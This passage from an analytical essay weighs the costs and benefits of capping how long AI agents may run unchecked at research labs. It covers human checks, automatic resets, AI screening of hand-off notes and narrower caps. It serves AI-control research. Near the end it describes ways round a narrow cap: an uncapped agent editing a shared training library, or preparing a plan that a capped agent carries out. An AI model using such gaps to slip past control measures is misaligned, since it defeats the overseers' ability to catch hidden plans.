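| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

An unbroken chain takes 15.6 units of human time. If the person uses whichever method takes the least time for each step separately, the job takes 35.4. If a cap forces one stop after step 2, the total is 16.7, only 7% more than the unbroken chain. If the stop falls after step 1, the person has to do or check the step that takes the most time separately, and the total goes back up to 35.4.

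A timer stops the agent regardless of which of these two places it has reached. A lab could reduce the disruption by warning the agent ten minutes before the limit so it can reach a sensible stopping point, or by letting the researcher choose the stopping point when she assigns the job.

Two of the model's simplifications would matter at a lab. It ignores the time the AI takes, and it assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. The economists point out that chaining can still be worthwhile if each extra step adds to the checking, as long as it adds less time than the step would take separately. In research, each step may add a lot. A reviewer who sees only the final result may need a whole day to find a mistake the agent made in the first hour, so an early check sometimes saves time.

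The data fit the model's predictions. In records of business processes, the steps that AI performs come in consecutive blocks more often than chance would produce. But those records describe ordinary companies, so they can't show how long the blocks are at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The price of human checks

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of what compulsory checks would take. In mid-August its research organisation averaged 3.1 agent-workdays, or 24.8 hours of agent time, per researcher per day. If every agent had to stop at the cap and wait for a five-minute check, a researcher with that much agent time would spend this long on checks:

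| Cap | Stops per day | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | About 50 | About 4 hours |
| 1 hour | About 25 | About 2 hours |
| 4 hours | About 6 | About half an hour |

Two hours is a quarter of an eight-hour day. If the researcher's output is proportional to the time she has left, an uplift of 2.5 falls to about 1.9, not counting any losses from splitting the work. The burden also grows as she uses more agents. By mid-October agent time had reached about 46 hours per researcher per day, and at that level a one-hour cap would take up nearly four hours of her day.

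The estimate is too high in two respects. It assumes that all agent time is in runs that reach the cap, but many runs end earlier, and the researcher looks at their results anyway. Some of the required checks would also replace help she already gives, since people often step in during long tasks.

Scheduled checks would also catch some problems sooner. Anthropic found that 32% of Claude Code users' interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action. An hourly check would often come when nothing needs attention.

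In another respect, the estimate may be too low, because five minutes is enough to read a page of notes but not to review an hour of an agent's code. At 15 minutes per check, a one-hour cap would take more than six hours of the researcher's day. She would then either run fewer agents or approve their work without reading it, which would defeat the purpose of the cap. Reviewing is already a strain at companies that use AI heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes this problem among developers it followed for 28 months, by the end of which AI tools wrote most of their code.

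Human checks would also stop most work at night. An agent that reaches its limit at seven in the evening has to wait until nine the next morning unless the lab pays someone to work overnight. For overnight jobs, that 14-hour wait could slow the work more than the check itself.

An automatic reset has none of these drawbacks. The harness stops the agent, saves whatever the rule allows and starts a new agent without anyone present. If each new agent spends five minutes of every hour getting oriented, the lab loses about 8% of its agents' time. For a researcher whose agents use $600 of computing a day, that is about $50. Most labs would much rather pay that than use a researcher's time on checks.

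Most of the burden of a one-hour cap therefore comes from the human check, not the reset. But the check also provides much of the safety benefit when agents can keep notes, because otherwise nobody reads what one agent leaves for the next. A lab could have a separate AI read every hand-off and send only the suspicious ones to a person, though the cap would then be only as reliable as that AI. If the AI flagged one hand-off in 50, a researcher with 24.8 hours of agent time a day would do about one check every two days under a one-hour cap.

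### What could make up the loss

Labs would adapt to a cap, partly with tools that some already use. Johnston and colleagues found that 96% of Codex users at OpenAI used at least one "skill", a stored set of instructions for a recurring job, in the week before June 11, compared with 27% of all Codex users. Skills save people from explaining the same context repeatedly, as they would otherwise have to do each time a capped agent restarted. OpenAI might therefore lose less from frequent resets than a company whose users write every brief from scratch.

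Running more agents at once is a less certain remedy. Brilliantov and colleagues ran three agents in parallel on the same machine, and their final results were no better than one agent's. When the agents could also message one another, the share of competitions in which they won a medal fell from 52% to 33%. The agents may have been competing for the machine's computing power, and the huge Fermat project succeeded with a different way of coordinating agents. Still, a lab can't assume that three agents running for one hour each will do as well as one agent running for three hours.

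A cap also matters less when something else is delaying the research. If a researcher's next experiment has to wait two days for processors, it makes little difference whether her agent finishes the code in three hours or five. OpenAI says that computing power limits its progress and may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. It also expects that computing power it can't use for restricted work will go to other research, as happened when it restricted Astra. Researchers would probably also shift their time to projects that fit within the cap. That would recover only part of the loss, because they would already have chosen those projects if they thought them the most valuable.

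### Rising costs and slower safety research

One serious objection is that a cap that sacrifices nothing with today's models could rule out most of what more reliable models could do, because greater reliability lets people use longer chains of unchecked steps. At 90% reliability per step, a 50-step chain succeeds about once in 200 attempts, so nobody would try it. At 99%, it succeeds 60% of the time. If a person spends five minutes checking the result of each attempt, a successful chain then takes about eight minutes of their time on average, including the checks on failed attempts. Checking every step would take more than four hours.

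Faster models partly offset this. An agent that works twice as fast gets twice as much done before the cap, and in the robot study, the model that succeeded soonest was hurt least by short attempts. But researchers tend to give better models harder jobs, so runs may not get shorter.

A lab could instead raise the cap as its models improve. The cap would then slow research less, but the longest runs would go to the most capable agents, which safety researchers worry about most. Regular reviews of the cap would at least make the lab decide openly how much risk to accept in exchange for speed.

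Another objection is that a cap would slow safety research too. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, and gives this as one reason for building it. A strict cap could have greatly slowed Anthropic's agent-run project on supervising stronger models.

Carlsmith's examples of useful short tasks are a partial reply, since many experiments and security tests would fit within a few hours. A cap would also give safety researchers more time relative to the problem if capability research relies heavily on long runs and safety research relies more on human thinking and short experiments, but it would make matters worse if safety research depends more on long runs. Nobody has published the figures to settle this. Exempting safety work would help only if the lab could tell it apart from capability work, and the exemption would let agents run longest on the systems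 meant to control other AIs.

### One lab or all of them

For a single lab, the main harm from a cap may be falling behind its rivals. In the mild case, starting from an uplift of 2.5, a 5% slower pace would put the lab about two and a half weeks behind after a year, compared with about 12 weeks in the severe case. Because rivals are so close behind, a leading lab could lose its position in the severe case. The lag would also grow each year, possibly faster than these figures suggest if better models help to build the next ones.

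If all the leading labs adopted the same cap, they would mostly keep their positions relative to one another. Each would reach a given result later, and the public would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. Someone who thinks AI development is moving too fast to be safe would consider much of that delay an advantage.

A common cap still wouldn't affect all labs equally. A lab that had organised its research around long overnight runs would lose more than one that relied on short tasks, and it might argue for a looser rule. Labs outside the agreement would also gain on those inside. This is the strongest reason for a lab to refuse to adopt a strict cap alone, but a much weaker reason to refuse a loose one. If a 24-hour cap with notes delays a lab's work by only a few days a year, the lab can try it without its rivals' agreement.

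### A narrower cap

A lab could also cap run length only for its most capable models, or only for its most sensitive work. A cap on sensitive work might apply to agents that can change the code for training, monitoring or securing other models, but not to an agent working overnight to speed up a website.

In the formula, a narrower cap reduces f because it applies to only some of the long runs. If only a fifth of the gain from long runs comes from sensitive work in the severe case, the cap removes about 13% of the total gain instead of 64%, and an uplift of 2.5 falls to 2.31 instead of 1.54. A lab could probably also have people check the sensitive work. If 5 of the researcher's 24.8 agent-hours were sensitive, an hourly five-minute check would take her 25 minutes a day.

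If a cap covers only a sensitive area, work done outside that area can still affect it. An uncapped agent could edit a shared code library that the training system uses, or spend three days preparing a plan that a capped agent then carries out in ten minutes. The lab would have to check whatever enters the sensitive area, which adds work. A cap on only the most capable models is easier to apply, since the lab knows which model is running, but researchers would move their long jobs to the second-best one. That may be acceptable if the second-best model is much less capable of carrying out a hidden plan, but it might not be if the two models are only a few months apart.
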